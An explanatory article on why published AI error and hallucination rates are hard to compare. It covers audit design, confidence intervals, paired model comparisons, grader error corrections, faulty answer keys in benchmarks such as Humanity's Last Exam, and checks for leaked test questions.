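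Here $F$ is the number of filings, $u$ the share written with AI, $e$ the share of those in which the AI invents something, $m$ the share of inventions that nobody removes before filing, and $d$ the share of those that a court writes about and the register records. Only $R$ is known. If lawyers used AI three times as often and courts caught twice the share of inventions, $R$ would rise sixfold with no change in the models. If the models' error rate also halved, $R$ would still triple. The growth of the register therefore doesn't show whether models are getting better or worse.

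Charlotin warns that the register does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. Its entries, like the striking failures that people post online, were selected because something went wrong. Researchers testing legal research tools can also count the good answers, which lets them calculate an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. These rates don't measure how many fabrications reach a judge, since a careful lawyer removes them first.

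### Why the rates can't be ranked

Comparing the two audits of AI Overviews that covered health, a reader might conclude that Google's health answers fell apart between spring and autumn 2026. The share of supported claims was 94.8% in the first and 56.7% in the second. But the audits differed in almost every respect:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Trending searches | Long questions from a benchmark |
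| Overviews | 74 | 3,481 |
| Evidence for a claim | Any page the overview cites | The pages cited for that statement |
| Claims with no citation of their own | Included | Excluded |
| No support found, but some cited pages unreadable | Counted as unsupported | Excluded |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, with a correction |
| Supported | 94.8% | 56.7% |

Google may also have changed the product between April and September. Measuring how much each of these differences contributes to the 38-point gap would require repeating one audit and changing one element at a time.

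News audits conflict in the same way. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of chatbots' answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT and Gemini had nearly the same rate of accuracy problems. These results don't establish that ChatGPT has since pulled ahead, because the studies used different questions, model versions and definitions of error. Forum AI counted any wrong date or number, while the broadcasters' 20% included only errors that a journalist considered significant.

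The mix of questions alone can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on settled facts | 2% | 5% |
| Wrong on breaking news | 40% | 30% |
| Audit with 90% settled facts, 10% breaking news | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Audit with 30% settled facts, 70% breaking news | 28.6% | 22.5% |

Product A does better in the first audit and Product B does better in the second, although neither product has changed. If one auditor tested only A with the second mix and another tested only B with the first, A would appear to make nearly four times as many errors as B.

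Comparisons within one audit are safer because the questions and graders are the same, but the definition of error still matters. Oumi tested AI Overviews before and after Google upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to Search Engine Land, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to more than half, which made the overviews harder for readers to verify.

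## Errors in the tests themselves

A measured error rate can be wrong even if the questions were well chosen. The sample may be too small, the grader may misjudge answers, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the model may have seen the questions in training. These faults make little difference to the score of a model that gets half the questions wrong, but if a model gets only 2% wrong, errors in the test may outnumber errors in the model's answers.

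### How many questions

If a model gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, but another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If many testers each calculated an interval from their own sample, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The margin formula used earlier for SimpleQA gives 3.6% to 6.4%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for rates near 0, gives 3.8% to 6.5%, so a tester could report "about 4% to 6.5%".

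The simple formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. A model that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance ($0.97^{100}$) of getting all 100 questions right. A perfect score on 100 questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. With no errors in $N$ questions, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/N$, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a model errs less than once in 1,000 questions, a tester needs about 3,000 questions with no errors.

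These calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much related questions increase the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this made DROP's standard error 3.05 times as large, so its questions give about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large. If the 1,000 questions in the first example were as closely related as MGSM's, the interval would widen to about 2.5% to 7.5%.

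Published confidence intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing models on the same questions

Suppose two invented models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 50 wrong and Model B gets 70 wrong:

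| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 920 | 30 |
| A wrong | 10 | 40 |

If we treat the results as two separate samples, the difference is 2.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 2.1, so it could be due to chance. But many of the same questions were hard for both models. Only the 40 questions that exactly one model got wrong help us tell which model is better, and B got 30 of them wrong. Comparing the models question by question reduces the margin to 1.2 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical.

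The choice of statistical test affects whether a result described earlier can be distinguished from chance. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA was 1.6 points higher than o4-mini's. If the two scores are treated as separate samples with one answer per question, the margin of error on their difference is about 1.7 points, slightly more than the gap itself. The researchers instead used a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often a gap this large appears. It appeared less than 1% of the time. They also seem to have averaged two answers per question, which would have reduced the noise further.

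Leaderboards add a further problem because they compare many models at once. 86 equally good models form 3,655 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would find a "significant" difference in about 180 of them. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about rank need both paired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Terven and colleagues did this for their five planned comparisons, which gave each a threshold of 1%.

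### Mistakes by graders

Exact matching, the strictest form of automatic grading, rejects many good answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses that a program had compared with lists of accepted answers. All 64 responses the program had marked correct were correct. Of the 62 it had marked wrong, 40 were right, 19 were wrong and three were unclear. The researchers chose the responses to cover different kinds of cases, so these figures don't give the program's overall error rate. ChatGPT suggested labels, and one person made the final decisions.

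A language model used as a grader can recognize different wordings of an answer, but it also makes mistakes. Terven and colleagues also tested one on 56 invented cases that required judgment. It gave the intended mark on 44 (79%), below the 90% they had required, so they didn't use it.

Model graders did better in *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test of individual claims. Two people checked 867 claims that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had labeled identically. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 between the models' labels and one person's, 0.85 between the models' labels and the other person's, and 0.92 between the two people. These were the easier cases, because the researchers had already removed every answer on which the two models disagreed about any claim. Before that step, kappa between people was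 only 0.80.

Small flaws in the grading instructions can also change a score. The original SimpleQA grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the answer key listed 2,111,578. When Haas and colleagues replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, found that the grader too readily marked irrelevant replies as "not attempted" instead of incorrect, which makes the error share look too low. One such reply named the wrong painter and never gave the name requested.

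Repeating a test doesn't reveal such problems. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, and the scores barely changed. But a grader that makes the same mistake every time also produces stable scores.

### Correcting for the grader

If a tester knows how often the grader is wrong, a formula can correct the measured rate. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong, and specificity is the share of right answers that it marks right. The grader's count of errors includes the wrong answers it catches and the right answers it rejects by mistake:

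$$\text{observed}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{true}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true})$$

Solving for the true error rate gives

$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 10% of answers wrong. The true rate is

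$$\frac{0.10+0.95-1}{0.90+0.95-1}=\frac{0.05}{0.85}\approx5.9\%$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are wrong. The grader marks 53 of these as wrong, along with 47 of the 941 right answers. Nearly half of the 100 reported errors are therefore right answers that were misgraded.

This grader overstates true error rates below one third and understates those above it. A model that never errs appears to be wrong 5% of the time, while one that is wrong 60% of the time appears to be wrong 56% of the time. The grader also shrinks the differences between good models. True error rates of 1% and 2% become reported rates of 5.9% and 6.7%, so a model that errs twice as often looks only slightly worse.

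People have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by checking a sample of the grader's decisions, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the 10% came from 1,000 answers, and the estimates of sensitivity and specificity came from 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. By Lee and colleagues' method, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0% to about 10%. Checking 1,000 right answers instead of 100 would narrow it to between 3.3% and 8.8%. The right answers matter most here because there are so many that even a small share of false alarms has a large effect. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample to find out which kind of answer needs more checking.

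The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on the checked sample and the full test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It tested how well GPT-5.4 judges whether two review comments are similar, estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 pairs, and applied those estimates to 65,704 pairs. The figures don't apply to grading factual answers, which is a different task. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of estimates for several models requires the grader to be equally reliable on all of them. It may not be, since Kalai and colleagues note that model graders sometimes accept wrong answers when they are long. The estimated error rate could then be too low for a model that writes long answers.

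The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to 0. It can also give impossible results. If the grader in the example had marked only 3% of answers wrong, the corrected rate would be −2.4%, which would suggest either chance or a poor estimate of specificity.

### Wrong answer keys

Even a perfect grader will reject a right answer if the answer key is wrong. To check the keys in SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues compared the linked sources with answers from models that could search the web. Of the 1,218 questions that remained at that stage, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or had sources that gave different answers. They removed another 44 because the sources gave numbers that differed from the key by more than 5%. Together, these made up 12% of the questions, though some of their keys may have been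 right. They also corrected other keys without removing the questions. After the removals, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score was 2.5 points higher.

Humanity's Last Exam has more serious problems, partly because of how its organizers selected questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and that about 13,000 questions passed the first test because leading models answered them incorrectly. A question with a wrong answer key passes this test easily, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. If just 2% of the attempts had a wrong key that no model matched, about 1,400 faulty questions would have passed, or 11% of the 13,000. Experts then reviewed the questions, but the organizers told them they didn't have to verify an answer if solving the question would take more than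 five minutes.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used both AI and human reviewers to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research contradicted about 30% of 321 answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. A conflict with published research doesn't prove that the exam's answer is wrong. Scale AI, one of the exam's organizers, did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

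*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar share from an independent review of physics questions, in which 16 of 99 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one reasonable answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

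The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. One question with a wrong answer key was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was what the acceptance rate is when the two models are identical. In theory it is exactly 1, but the key gave less than 1 because of tiny differences in hardware calculations.

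The researchers then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

| Model | All text-only questions | Only those with a corrected question or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |

If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, about 26% of the text-only questions needed a correction. This estimate divides Gemini's overall gain of 7.8 points by its gain of 29.9 points on the corrected questions, and GPT-5.2's gains give the same share. No two of the seven models in the published results swapped places after the corrections, so the original exam ranked the models more reliably than it measured their accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error also fell from 45 to 36, so part of its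 apparent overconfidence came from faults in the test.

Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and check faults. This could have favored answers that models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions. A question can also become outdated, and their list of 19 kinds of defect includes problems that later theoretical results have made invalid.

Agreement among models helps find suspicious answer keys but is a poor way to correct them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key, and found two wrong keys in a 28-question high school statistics exam. In a larger check of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged a question if at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. An automatic check of about 1,000 flagged questions against official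 sources found the key wrong in only 23.8% and right in 65.4%, so accepting the models' answer each time would have introduced far more errors than it fixed.

People may not be able to determine whether a test's labels are correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), human annotators rechecked suspicious labels in tests of fact-checking systems and agreed with each other only 52.4% of the time.

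### Why key errors matter most for good models

Suppose 3% of a test's keys are wrong, and no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. Every model then loses those questions:

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of measured errors from questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 24% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 76% |

Wrong answer keys hardly affect the weakest model's measured error rate, but they account for three quarters of the best model's measured errors, making its measured rate four times the true one. Removing easy questions makes this worse. When Artificial Analysis dropped questions from AA-Omniscience that no longer separated the best models, it probably kept any with wrong keys, because those questions look hard. Kelly and colleagues reduced this risk in Humanity's First Exam by also having people solve each task.

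A model that answered every question correctly would score 97% on the test in this example. A higher score would mean that the model had matched some of the wrong answers in the key, most likely because its training data included them.

### Leaked questions

Published test questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data. One way to check for this is to keep some questions private. If the public and private questions are equally hard, a model that has memorized the public ones will do better on them. Humanity's Last Exam kept a private set for this purpose. It also lists models released after the exam separately, because their developers had access to the public questions.

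Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The correlation between models' net scores on the public and private questions was 0.991, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. This is good evidence that leaks had not raised public scores for models in general.

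Both numbers are necessary. If leaked answers had raised every model's score by ten points, the correlation would be just as high, but the average gap would show the increase. A few exceptions, however, would barely change the average. If two of the 86 models had each gained ten points, it would have moved by only 0.23 points. A buyer interested in one model therefore needs that model's own gap.

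The comparison also can't separate leaks from differences in difficulty. If the public questions were three points harder, a gain of nearly three points from leaks would produce the same small gap. The comparison also can't detect anything that raises both scores equally. For example, training a model on many questions written in the style of the public ones would help with the private ones too. Private questions can also leak, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the questions to that company. The result describes models at the launch of version 1.1, and later models have had more time to learn the public questions.

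### What a reported error rate should state

- The exact model or product, its settings, the date, and whether it could search the web.
- Where the questions came from, how the testers selected them, and which models they used to filter them.
- What counts as an error, what the denominator is, and how the testers treated abstentions and partial answers.
- The number of questions, any groups of related questions, and a 95% interval that allows for them.
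- For a comparison of two models, how many questions each model alone got wrong.
- Who or what graded the answers, with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on a sample that people checked.
- How the testers checked the answer key, and what share of it they found wrong or ambiguous.
- Which questions are public, since when, and the model's separate scores on public and private ones.
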